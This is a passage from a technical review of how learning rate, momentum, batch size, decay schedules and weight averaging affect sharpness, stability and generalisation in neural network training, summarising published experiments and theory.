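Cohen and colleagues found no fixed level for SGD. The largest eigenvalue of the full-batch Hessian ended up lower with smaller batches and higher learning rates, but did not settle at any value that they could predict. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, identified a different quantity that does settle at 2/η. For a batch with gradient g and Hessian H, both computed on that batch alone, they define

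batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[‖g‖²],

where E is the average over batches. It measures the curvature that SGD meets along its own steps. On a quadratic loss, a step changes the loss on the batch that produced it by −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg. The average of this change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Above that level, the average step increases the loss on the very examples it was meant to fit.

In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there across a range of learning rates and batch sizes. The largest full-batch eigenvalue levelled off at the same time, but at a lower value. Because batches vary in sharpness, a run of sharp ones occasionally triggered a catapult, after which sharpness began to rise again.

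SGD at a constant learning rate fluctuates even in a very flat valley. Andreyev and Beneventano show that whenever it does, a ratio similar to batch sharpness, with the full-batch Hessian in the numerator and the squared full-batch gradient in the denominator, is about 2/η. A quantity that hovers at 2/η therefore does not by itself show that the curvature has adapted to the learning rate. To test for instability, they raised the learning rate or shrank the batch partway through training. The fluctuations should grow only somewhat if noise alone causes them, but at a stability limit the change should cause a catapult. Catapults occurred only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, which is much better evidence of a limit than the plateau alone.

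Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch eigenvalue stays below 2/η. They add noise to the two rules for x and y. Sharpness can only level off if x² averages 2α/β, as before. Gradient noise now supplies part of this oscillation, so the instability has to supply less, and the balance moves to a sharpness below the threshold. If σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the steepest direction, the gap is

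ηβσ²/(4α).

Since σ² is proportional to 1/B, halving the batch size should double the gap. Liao and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, where the threshold is 200:

| Network | Full batch | Batch of 1,000 | Batch of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | – | 131 |

In the fully connected network, the gap between SGD and full-batch training shrank as B^(−1.27), somewhat faster than the predicted B^(−1). The experiments support the formula's scaling better than its predicted gap size, which depends heavily on how one measures α. The derivation also assumes that α, β and the Hessian stay constant once sharpness has levelled off.

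### Momentum

Momentum raises the threshold for full-batch training. If each step keeps a fraction m of the previous one, gradient descent is stable up to a sharpness of 2(1 + m)/η, and Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness rise to this level. With small batches, momentum has the opposite effect. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026), Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues found that batch sharpness levels off near 2(1 − m)/η. At a learning rate of 0.01 and with m = 0.9, the limit is 380 for full-batch training and 20 for small batches, compared with 200 without momentum.

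For one direction, a single condition connects the two cases:

a/(1 + m) + v/(a(1 − m)) ≤ 2/η.

Momentum relaxes the part of the limit that comes from the average curvature, because successive overshoots have opposite signs and partly cancel. It tightens the part that comes from differences between batches, because it carries each random push over many steps. When this second part dominates, the limit is the same as for plain SGD with a learning rate of η/(1 − m), a combination that also appears in the noise scale. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batches of up to 16 were small enough for the second part to dominate. Andreyev and colleagues place much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training between the extremes where one part or the other dominates.

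They also compared SGD with momentum to plain SGD at the matching learning rate of η/(1 − m). The largest eigenvalue levelled off at about the same value in both, but the weights followed different paths. A stability limit therefore restricts which minima a run can reach but does not determine which one it finds. Their experiments used squared error and models no larger than an 18-layer residual network.

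### The largest steps that still converge

If a higher learning rate forces training into flatter regions, one could try the highest rate that converges. *Flatland* (Galli, Fox and colleagues, 2026) does this with full-batch gradient descent and squared error. Before each step, the method doubles the step size until the loss would exceed a reference value based on recent losses, and halves it if the loss would already be too high. Since the reference can be above the current loss, the loss may rise temporarily. The product of step size and sharpness was often above 2 from the start of training.

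In most cases, sharpness fell to 2/K, where K is the number of classes. It cannot go lower, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to each output-layer bias is always 2/K. But runs that reached this level within about 100 steps stopped learning. More than 95% of the units in at least one layer output almost zero, hardly any gradient reached the hidden layers, and accuracy was no better than guessing. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so these points were not minima.

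Keeping the step size below K raises the ceiling 2/η above 2/K, which was enough to prevent the problem. A 34-layer residual network on SVHN then reached a low loss and better test accuracy, at a sharpness only slightly above the minimum. Galli and colleagues caution that they used only 5,000 training images. Still, their failed runs show that low sharpness is no use if the network hasn't fitted the data.

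### What decay does to the threshold

Lowering the learning rate raises the threshold. Cohen and colleagues trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness settled at 200, then cut the rate to 2/300 at step 6,000. Sharpness immediately began rising and levelled off at the new threshold of 300. The higher learning rate, rather than any property of the region training had reached, had kept sharpness at 200.

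SGD with momentum behaves the same way. When Andreyev and colleagues lowered the learning rate, lowered the momentum or enlarged the batch partway through training, batch sharpness rose towards its new limit. Increasing the batch size instead of decaying the learning rate therefore also allows more sharpening. Warmup does the opposite because each increase in the learning rate lowers the limit. In their tutorial, Wu and colleagues describe warmup as a way to steer training into flatter regions.

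A typical step decay changes the threshold far more than the cut from 2/200 to 2/300. Cutting the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the threshold from 20 to 200, and another tenfold cut raises it to 2,000. These are upper limits, and sharpness approaches them only if something keeps increasing it. In the equations for x and y, sharpness increases because of α, which depends on the gradient of the loss and vanishes at a perfect fit. A decay late in training, when the loss is already close to zero, should therefore increase sharpness less than one made while the loss is still high.

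The threshold also can't explain why a decayed run would end at a flatter minimum than a run with a low rate throughout. If both finish at a learning rate of 0.01, both have the same final sharpness limit of 200. Any lasting difference has to come from where the high-rate phase left the weights and how much sharpening followed the decay.

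## Why does starting high and then decaying differ from staying low?

A high-rate phase changes the final network only if its effect lasts through the decay. The phase could leave the network in a different valley or at a different position within the same one, or it could affect what the network has already learned when the rate falls.

### The order of learning

Li and colleagues compared initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10, dividing both by five at epochs 60, 120 and 150. The network that started at 0.01 was more accurate until the first decay, but after 200 epochs it classified 84.9% of held-out images correctly, against 90.4% for the network that started at 0.1. They argue that the learning rate changes the order in which a network learns the patterns in its data, so a network with lower accuracy early on may still be better placed to improve.

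To prove that this can happen, they constructed data with two kinds of pattern. In the linear pattern, each example contains a noisy vector in d dimensions, and the label depends on which side of a plane the vector lies. A simple classifier can fit this pattern, but it needs many examples to locate the plane. In the clustered pattern, the vector lies along one of three almost identical directions, and the middle direction has the opposite label to the outer two. No linear classifier can separate the middle direction from the outer two, but a network that has learned to do so needs few examples to generalise.

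Suppose that 20% of the examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the clustered one, and 60% both. At a low learning rate, the network quickly learns the clustered pattern. It then classifies the 60% correctly without using their linear part, so these examples produce almost no gradient, and the network has to learn the linear pattern mostly from the 20% that contain only that pattern. At a high rate, the network can't learn the clustered pattern at first, so it learns the linear one from the 80% of examples that contain it. After the decay, it learns the clustered pattern from the remaining 20%.

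The proof depends on which of the network's ReLU units are active for a given input. The network can only label the middle direction differently from its neighbours if some units switch on or off between directions that are very close together. The proof adds Gaussian noise to every gradient, and a high learning rate turns this into large random movements of the weights, which keep changing which units are active. The network's output for the middle direction therefore stays close to the average of its outputs for the outer two, so it can't give the middle direction a different label. The linear pattern doesn't depend on such a precise arrangement of units. Once the rate falls, the set of active units hardly changes, so the network can fit the clusters without losing the linear pattern.

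In the formal version, about d/2 training examples have only the linear pattern, which is too few to locate a plane in d dimensions. The network trained at a low rate therefore misclassifies a constant fraction of such examples at test time, while the network trained with the decayed schedule misclassifies a fraction of roughly √(d/N), where N is the total number of training examples. Both networks reach a low training loss. The theorem assumes artificial noise that is equally strong in all directions instead of batch noise, and a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained.

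Li and colleagues then tried to produce the same effect in real images. They placed a 7 × 7 pixel patch containing a faint signal of the class in the centre of many CIFAR-10 images. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% showed only a patch and 64% had both. One network started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30, while another stayed at 0.004 for all 60 epochs. The low-rate network learned the patch almost immediately, and the other learned it only after the decay. The table gives accuracy on images without patches, with networks trained on ordinary images for comparison.

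| Schedule | Trained with patches | Trained on 10,000 ordinary images | Trained on all ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, then low | 87.6% | 76% | 90% |
| Low throughout | 69.9% | 65% | 83% |

With patches in the training set, the low-rate network did only slightly better than it would have with 10,000 ordinary images, about the number of patch-free images in that set. The network trained with the decayed schedule lost little accuracy. This is good evidence that learning order can affect the final network, because the comparison columns account for the decayed schedule's general advantage. However, Li and colleagues tuned the strength of the patch signal so that networks would learn it differently under the two schedules, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap on ordinary CIFAR-10 comes from learning order.

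If random movement of the hidden units delays learning of the harder pattern, adding noise should also help at a low learning rate. Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise before every activation layer and reduced the noise during training. On ordinary CIFAR-10, this raised the low-rate network's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%, close to the 90.4% reached with a high initial rate, although they ran the test only once. On CIFAR-10 with patches, it raised accuracy from 69.9% to 81.4%.

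### Noisy examples and complex patterns

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a related explanation, that starting with a low rate does harm because the network memorises noisy examples. The paper uses a purpose-built dataset with ten categories. Half the examples contain one of 10 simple patterns for their category, and the other half contain one of 100 complex ones. A network with a decaying rate learned the simple patterns quickly, and after each decay most of its improvement came from the complex patterns. Networks with constant rates learned more of the complex patterns when the rate was lower.

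On this clean dataset, a low constant rate ended up about as accurate as the decayed schedule. When You et al. made 10% of the data noisy, the network trained at the low rate fitted more of the noise and became less accurate on the complex patterns. The high initial rate suppressed this memorisation.

The result without noise is consistent with the mechanism Li and colleagues proposed. Each example in You's dataset contains only one kind of pattern, so learning one can't remove the training signal for another in the same example. The two explanations may apply to different data, since a low learning rate can do harm by letting the network fit errors or fit a real but narrow signal too soon. Under both explanations, learning a complex pattern early isn't harmful in itself.

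### The same effect in linear regression

The learning-rate schedule can matter even when the loss has only one minimum, because training usually stops before reaching it. Nakkiran (2020) showed this in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, using a linear regression with two weights and no gradient noise. Li and colleagues had considered non-convexity essential to their effect because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum.

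Each input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with equal probability, and the label is the corresponding one of two unknown numbers. Let a and b be the errors in the two weights. The test loss is ½a² + ½b². Now draw three training examples. With probability 3/4, one input appears twice and the other once. If the first appears twice, the training loss is

⅔a² + ⅓b².

The training loss gives *a* twice as much weight as *b*, although the test loss weights them equally. With very small steps, gradient descent reduces *a* twice as fast as *b*, so mostly *b* remains when training stops. This is the worse outcome because *b* counts for less in the training loss than in the test loss.

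The curvature is 4/3 along a and 2/3 along b, so the stability threshold for a is a learning rate of 1.5. At exactly this rate, each step multiplies a by −1 and b by 0, so a keeps changing sign without shrinking while b reaches zero in one step. After the decay, only a is left to reduce. The table shows the results when both errors start at 1 in magnitude and training stops at a loss of 0.01.

| Schedule | Remaining error a | Remaining error b | Training loss | Test loss |
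|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small rate throughout | 0.028 | 0.168 | 0.01 | 0.0146 |
| 1.5, then very small | 0.122 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

The test loss is almost twice as high without the high-rate phase, and Nakkiran proved that the ratio can come arbitrarily close to two. In this example, the benefit comes from the high rate rather than the decay. A constant rate of 1.4, just below the threshold, shrinks b by a factor of 15 at every step and a by only 13%. It brings the training loss below 0.01 in 15 steps, with a test loss of 0.0068. Decay is necessary only if the rate is too high for a to shrink.

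If training continued to the exact minimum, both schedules would end at the same point. Nakkiran argues that stopping early is realistic because a classifier trained with cross-entropy never reaches a loss of exactly zero. The benefit also requires that the steepest direction of the training loss matter less on new data. This is always true in this example, where the direction is steep only because its input happened to appear twice, but in a real network the steepest direction could equally be one that matters. *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods* (2022) extends this line of work to other convex problems, again using plain gradient descent.

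Differences between valleys can't explain Nakkiran's result, because his problem has only one valley. But Nakkiran notes that real neural networks have many, and that a high initial learning rate seems to influence which one SGD enters.

### What is left after the decay

Sharpness is the obvious place to look for a lasting difference between the two schedules. *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks* (Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that sharpness often rises early in training. The break-even point is the first moment when SGD reaches its stability limit along the steepest direction. A run with a higher learning rate or smaller batches should reach this point at a lower sharpness, and in the paper's model it never enters a sharper region afterwards.

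In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue peaked at 26 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211 with a rate of 0.01, close to the full-batch thresholds of 20 and 200. The peaks came early, when training accuracy was near 60%. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance of example gradients also peaked lower at the higher rate, at 0.68 instead of 3.30, so gradients varied less between examples. Smaller batches had a similar effect. Jastrzębski and colleagues measured gradient variance with a fixed batch size of 128 and found that it peaked at 5.6 for a network trained with batches of 10 and at 10.9 for one trained with batches of 100.

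These measurements show that the learning rate affects SGD's path from early in training. They are weaker evidence about where SGD ends up, because sharpness can start rising again after a decay. Jastrzębski and colleagues left the connection with test accuracy to future work.

There is stronger evidence that SGD stays in the same valley as the learning rate decays. Sadrtdinov and colleagues separated the two phases by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at many different fixed rates for 200 epochs, then continuing from each result at several low rates. They used a version of the network whose outputs don't change when its weights are rescaled, and held the length of the weight vector fixed so that weight growth couldn't alter the effective step size.

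| Rate in the first phase | State before finishing | Result of finishing at a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low enough to converge | At a minimum | No better than the best constant rate |
| Slightly above the convergence threshold | Loss hovers | High accuracy at every finishing rate |
| Higher, but not divergent | Loss hovers at a higher level | Lower accuracy, which varies with the finishing rate |
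| Divergent | Random guessing | Sometimes better than a standard start |

When the first phase used a learning rate slightly above the threshold, networks finished at the lowest and highest of the low rates had weights that were close together, and the error did not rise along the straight line between them. An earlier version of the study, *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization* (2023), describes them as effectively the same minimum. For these starting rates, the first phase had already determined the region, and the final phase only moved the weights to the bottom of it. Training from scratch at the same low rates usually led to worse minima.

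At higher initial rates, the finishing rate influenced which minimum the network reached. Runs that finished at different low rates ended in minima that were far apart, and as the initial rate rose further, a barrier in training error appeared between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that lowering the rate gradually through the best band avoided much of the loss in accuracy seen with a single large drop. A gradual schedule may therefore reduce the harm from an initial rate that is too high.

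Once a network had converged at a low learning rate, lowering the rate further or averaging its weights made no noticeable difference, but raising the rate could move it to a better minimum. Even then, it was not considerably better than a network trained at the higher rate from the start.

The learned features change with the region. On synthetic data with known features, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that networks used fewer and more relevant features as the initial rate rose to the top of the best band. Above that band, networks gradually lost the ability to extract useful features. High rates therefore encourage sparse features only up to a limit, and the sparsest networks were also roughly the ones that generalised best. Conventionally trained networks, whose weight length was free to change, behaved similarly.

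To study what a network learns after each decay, Kaichao You and colleagues trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet with two decays and tested how well its features transferred to other image datasets. ImageNet accuracy was 54.0% just before the first decay, 69.3% just before the second and 75.9% at the end of training. On a dataset of sketches, a classifier using the network's fixed features from those three points scored 64.3%, 64.6% and 64.2%, so the features learned at the high rate were already as useful for sketches as the final ones. On the three other datasets, training after the decays helped, but each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought less improvement after the second decay than after the first. Kaichao You and colleagues take this as evidence that later features are more complex and specific. Accuracy on the other datasets might also have grown more slowly because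 it was already high.

### How long to stay high

If the high-rate phase only had to find a region, it could end once the training loss stopped falling. You et al. tested a rule that lowers the rate when the smoothed loss levels off. On ImageNet, the rule shortened training from 90 epochs to 81, and accuracy was 75.9%, compared with 75.8% without it.

In *Understanding the Generalization Benefits of Late Learning Rate Decay*, Ren, Ma and Ying (2024) found what seems to be the opposite result. They trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. They also branched off separate runs at many points from epoch 200 onwards and trained each for another 1,000 epochs at 0.01. The timing of the decay had little effect on the final training loss, particularly for decays after about epoch 500, when the high-rate run had levelled off, but later decays gave a lower final test loss.

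Both experiments can be right. The rule from You et al. saved only nine epochs, whereas Ren et al. compared decays hundreds of epochs apart. You et al. also measured accuracy rather than test loss, which depends on how confident the network is in its predictions. A long high-rate phase could improve the network too slowly for the difference to be noticeable over nine epochs.

Ren and colleagues attribute the improvement to drift along the minima and analyse it in a model with output

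‖w‖^γ wᵀx,

where γ stands for the effect of depth. The model is overparameterised, and its perfect fits form a surface. In the initial phase, SGD approaches this surface. It then moves along the surface while the training loss merely fluctuates, and after the decay it settles at a nearby point. With label noise, Ren and colleagues proved that the middle phase leads, with high probability over the training data, to the solution with the smallest weights. The speed of the drift is proportional to ησ²γ, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. At γ = 0 the model is an ordinary linear regression whose curvature is the same everywhere, and the drift disappears.

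The smallest solution often generalises well because it is zero in every direction that none of the training inputs contain. The data carry no information about the true predictor in those directions, so the nonzero values that a larger solution has there are arbitrary. The smallest solution isn't necessarily the best one for new data, though, because the true values may not be zero.

This theory doesn't directly cover the VGG-11 runs, which had ordinary batch noise and no added label noise. But it does suggest how the region could be determined early even though decaying late helps. Training may settle on a region within a few thousand steps, as the freezing experiments suggest, and then keep moving within it while the learning rate stays high.

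The benefit of decay also seems to depend on gradient noise. When You et al. trained on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, decaying the learning rate at different times made almost no difference to training loss or test accuracy. They argue that because the network's largest Hessian eigenvalues were around 200, no learning rate could make training oscillate without diverging. The edge-of-stability experiments cast doubt on this explanation because they show that sharpness can adjust to the learning rate, but the observation still holds for the rates You et al. tried.

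### Averaging the weights instead

Decaying the learning rate also removes the random movement that keeps the loss above the bottom of the valley. Averaging the weights over many steps can do this without changing the learning rate. The idea comes from work by David Ruppert and Boris Polyak around 1990.

Take one direction of a quadratic valley with curvature λ, where the gradient noise has variance s². At a small constant rate η, the weight hovers around the minimum with variance

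ηs²/(2λ).

The average of the last T steps has a much smaller variance, approximately

s²/(λ²T),

provided that T is much larger than 1/(ηλ), the number of steps it takes the weight to lose track of its earlier position. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the hovering variance is 0.05s². Averaging 2,000 steps reduces it to 0.0005s², the same as lowering the rate to 0.001 and waiting for the weight to settle.

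In a nearly flat direction, with λ = 0.001, the weight takes about 10,000 steps to approach the minimum. Averaging the last 2,000 steps removes little noise there and gives roughly the weight's position 1,000 steps earlier. Averaging therefore works best when the steep directions cause most of the excess loss and progress along the flat directions is slow.

Averaging also requires the weights to stay in a region where the loss is roughly convex. On the toy loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both minima, but the loss at their average, (1.25, 1.25), is 0.16. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that averaging five checkpoints worked well after training at a rate slightly above the convergence threshold, where the weights seem to bounce between the walls of one basin, but worked worse at higher rates. In the earlier version of their study, averaging gave almost the same accuracy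 across the whole best band of learning rates, while the accuracy from finishing at a low rate had a clear peak within that band.

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging, the version used in these experiments. It found that the averages lie in much broader optima than the endpoints of conventional SGD, even though the individual weight settings being averaged need not be good solutions. The average usually isn't used in the updates, so it doesn't change SGD's path and can't lead it into a new valley. If averaging can replace a decay, then much of the decay's immediate benefit must come from removing noise.

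It is less clear how fully averaging can replace a decay. *Through the River* (2025) describes large-scale pre-training work in which a constant rate with averaging matched decayed schedules at any point in the run, though it required storing an extra copy of the weights. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaging behaves like a faster decay, but that replacing the schedule entirely gave worse results on AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. We would expect such a shortfall if the model also learns patterns in the low-rate phase that it could not learn at the high rate.

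### Can a low rate catch up?

In *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, Li, Lyu and Arora (2020) question whether the high initial rate is necessary. Their argument concerns networks with both normalisation layers and weight decay, which most image classifiers combine.

Only the direction of the weights before a normalisation layer affects the network's output. The gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖, so the direction changes at an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate. As the weights grow, the effective rate falls even if η stays constant.

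Two processes control the length. The gradient is perpendicular to w, so every step makes the vector slightly longer, while weight decay of strength δ makes it shorter. Let S be the mean squared length of a batch gradient when the weights have length 1. To a good approximation, each step gives

‖w‖² → (1 − 2ηδ)‖w‖² + η²S/‖w‖².

The two effects balance when ‖w‖² = √(ηS/(2δ)). The effective rate at this point is

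η/‖w‖² = √(2ηδ/S).

The equilibrium that SGD reaches depends on the learning rate η and the weight decay δ only through their product ηδ, which Li, Lyu and Arora call the intrinsic learning rate. The influence of the initial learning rate and the initial size of the weights fades over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηδ).

A tenfold cut in η immediately lowers the effective rate tenfold. But the weights then shrink, which raises the effective rate until it is only √10, or about 3.2, times lower than before the cut. Li, Lyu and Arora use this to explain why test error often rises again some time after a decay, and why people commonly stop training soon after the last decay.

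They conjecture that the network's predictions also reach an equilibrium in about 1/(ηδ) steps, after which their distribution no longer depends on the history of the run. To test this, they trained 32-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with five random schedules of learning rate and weight decay. They then gave all five networks the same settings, and the accuracies converged. After a final decay at epoch 1,000, with weight decay removed, all five reached a test accuracy of about 95%.

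On MNIST, a comparison of 500 networks per schedule found that the distributions of predictions for individual test images also appeared to match. The equilibrium applies only to predictions. On CIFAR-10, the distance between a run's weights at two times kept increasing with the time between them, so the weights had not reached equilibrium.

The conjecture implies that a low learning rate should eventually do as well as a high rate followed by a decay. In the most direct test, a network trained at a rate of 0.001 for 5,000 epochs before a final decay. Its test accuracy matched that of the usual schedule, which started at 0.1. Lower intrinsic rates gave better accuracy after the final decay if the network had reached equilibrium first. On this view, a high initial rate mainly helps the network reach equilibrium sooner.

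With δ = 0.0005, a batch size of 128 and no momentum, the time 1/(ηδ) is about 51 epochs of CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1, 512 at 0.01 and 5,120 at 0.001. A 200-epoch comparison between 0.1 and 0.01, like the one that showed the gap between 90.4% and 84.9%, may therefore end before the low-rate network has caught up.

This also helps reconcile the result with the experiments of Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in which low rates never matched the best schedules. They held the length of the weights fixed, so a low rate stayed low and the network converged. With weight decay, a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1 lowers the effective rate at equilibrium only tenfold, and the network keeps moving. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also limit their claim to reasonable training times.

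This evidence therefore challenges the common belief that good generalisation requires a high initial rate, at least for normalised image classifiers trained with weight decay for a very long time. It doesn't extend to networks without normalisation and weight decay, because the argument gives no mechanism that would restore their effective rate. The equilibrium is also a conjecture supported by experiments, and it has exceptions, such as when every unit is inactive at the start. Even the network that started at a rate of 0.001 still needed a final decay.

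## Is it the noise or the step size that improves test accuracy?

Raising the learning rate lengthens every step and also amplifies the noise, so comparing learning rates at one batch size can't separate the two effects. Changing the batch size at a fixed learning rate changes only the noise in each step, so most of the evidence comes from comparing small and large batches. These comparisons are also confounded, because a run with larger batches usually takes fewer steps.

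### What else changes with the batch size

One epoch on N examples takes N/B steps. On the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 200 epochs amount to about 78,000 steps with batches of 128 and only about 2,400 with batches of 4,096. The large-batch run has less noise, but its weights also get fewer chances to move, usually end closer to where they started, and may fit the training data less well. Any of these differences could lower test accuracy. Researchers have used three designs to deal with this, and each leaves something unequal:

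| Comparison | Run with batches of 4,096 | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal epochs | 200 epochs, 2,400 steps | 32 times fewer steps |
| Equal steps | 6,400 epochs, 78,000 steps | 32 times as many examples processed |
| No limit | Until the loss stops falling | The length of the run, and it is hard to tell when training has finished |

An appendix to *Exploring Landscapes for Better Minima along Valleys* (2025) shows that comparing batch sizes at equal epochs can be misleading. In a small regression task with Adam, training finished within about 20 epochs with batches of 256 but took about 2,000 with batches of 32,768. Because the larger batches were 128 times the size, the two runs needed roughly similar numbers of steps. The large-batch loss also fell in sudden drops, which came after a run of ordinary length would have ended.

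The learning rate complicates all three designs. A rate chosen for small batches may work poorly for large ones. But scaling the rate in proportion to the batch size keeps η/B constant, which removes much of the difference in noise that the comparison is meant to test.

### Training until the loss stops falling

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues drew attention to the lower test accuracy of networks trained with large batches in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016). They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or 10% of the training set. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but large batches always gave lower test accuracy, by between 0.2 percentage points on MNIST and 5.3 for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Many papers call this difference the generalisation gap, but that term also means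 the difference between training and test performance, so "large-batch gap" is clearer.

The large-batch solutions were also roughly 9 to 220 times sharper, measured by the largest relative rise in loss that Keskar and colleagues could find in a small box around each solution. Small-batch training moved the weights 3 to 10 times as far from their starting point. They also tried switching from small to large batches partway through training. Switching early was no better than using large batches throughout, but switching after enough small-batch epochs led to flatter and more accurate solutions. They concluded that noise pushes the weights out of sharp basins early in training.

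Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) point out weaknesses in this design in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*. Keskar and colleagues used the same learning rate for both batch sizes. Their networks also contained batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using statistics from the current batch, so a larger batch probably changed the training objective as well as the noise. A flat loss curve also doesn't prove that training has finished. Shallue and colleagues needed thousands of large-batch epochs before performance stopped improving, even on the simple MNIST dataset.

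### Equal numbers of steps

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) removed these differences one at a time. The table shows validation accuracy for a 44-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Each row from the third onwards adds a change to the row above it.

| Training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Batches of 128 | 92.83% |
| Batches of 4,096, same number of epochs | 86.10% |
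| Learning rate multiplied by √32 | 89.30% |
| Normalisation statistics from groups of 128 | 90.50% |
| Same number of steps as with batches of 128 | 93.07% |

The full set of changes beat small-batch training in five of six combinations of network and dataset, and fell 0.13 percentage points short in the other. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the large-batch gap comes from too few updates, not from the batch size itself.

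But this doesn't mean noise is unimportant, because the square-root rule keeps the random part of each step the same size. The two runs took the same number of steps, so their total random movement was about the same. The runs differed in the full-gradient part of each step, which was √32, or about 5.7, times larger in the large-batch run.

Hoffer and colleagues also found that the weights' distance from their starting point grew with the logarithm of the number of steps. They first explained this as a random walk over barriers in the loss. If barriers rise in proportion to the distance travelled, and the time to cross one grows exponentially with its height, then distance grows logarithmically with time. They later noted that logistic regression on separable data produces the same growth without any barriers, so the growth alone can't show that SGD crosses them.

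Shallue and colleagues tuned much more thoroughly, choosing the learning rate, momentum and any decay schedule separately for each batch size, usually from 100 trials. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of dataset, network and optimiser. In every case, doubling a small batch halved the number of steps needed to reach a target error, but this benefit shrank and then disappeared as batches grew. Larger batches gave lower validation error when the number of steps was fixed, while smaller ones did when the number of epochs was fixed. When they trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for long enough that more training hardly helped, the differences between batch sizes were too small to distinguish from chance.

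Shallue and colleagues reported no evidence that larger batches necessarily harm performance, but on ImageNet, a 50-layer residual network with batches above 16,384 could not reach the target error within the training budget without label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain of each label. Label smoothing reduced error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. They confirmed that it reduced overfitting, which fits the idea that small batches already supply some regularisation through noise.

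Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 steps at every batch size and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They searched a grid of initial rates, training 15 networks per rate. Each run held the learning rate constant for the first half of training, then halved it every 488 steps. They always computed normalisation statistics over 64 examples. The table shows some of the results, with learning rates already divided by 1 − m to account for the momentum coefficient m.

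| Batch size | Epochs | Best learning rate | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 4 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 8 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 4 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 32 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 32 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

Test accuracy first rises with batch size, because the network processes more data and fits it better. It then falls. Poor optimisation can't explain the drop, because the two largest batch sizes still reach a lower training loss than a batch size of 2,048 does. Nor can training for too long, at least at a batch size of 16,384, where training for fewer steps didn't raise accuracy. Hoffer and colleagues would have missed the drop because they tested no batch size above 8,192.

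This is the best evidence that small batches can improve generalisation itself, but η/B doesn't explain all of the improvement. At the best learning rates, η/B was about 0.0005 for batches of 8,192 and 0.002 for batches of 16,384. The run with batches of 8,192 therefore had less noise, yet it was two percentage points more accurate. Very high learning rates may have caused some of the accuracy loss at the largest batch sizes.

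In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As runs became longer, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, while the rate that gave the best test accuracy fell by only a factor of two. When they tuned the initial and final rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stopped changing beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. So a high initial rate does more than compensate for short training, at least over this range. But because the batch size was fixed, noise and step size changed together. Smith and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the schedule and networks they used.

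### When noise makes training longer

Training without a limit doesn't fully isolate noise either, because noise affects how long training takes. Sclocchi and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the network classifies it correctly by a set margin, so each run had a definite end. Training time (steps multiplied by the learning rate) grew in proportion to η/B and somewhat faster than linearly with the number of training examples. The weights also moved further. In a perceptron, a classifier with a single layer of weights, the researchers traced this to noise that enlarged weights irrelevant to the task. The useful weights then had to grow larger before the classifier could fit every example.

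Whether noise helped depended on the network's scale at initialisation, set by multiplying its output by a factor α. When α is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. When α is small, the weights have to change substantially, and the network learns features. In both main examples, with 1,024 training images, the lowest test error occurred at small α, and the noise level that produced it rose and fell with the highest level at which training still converged.

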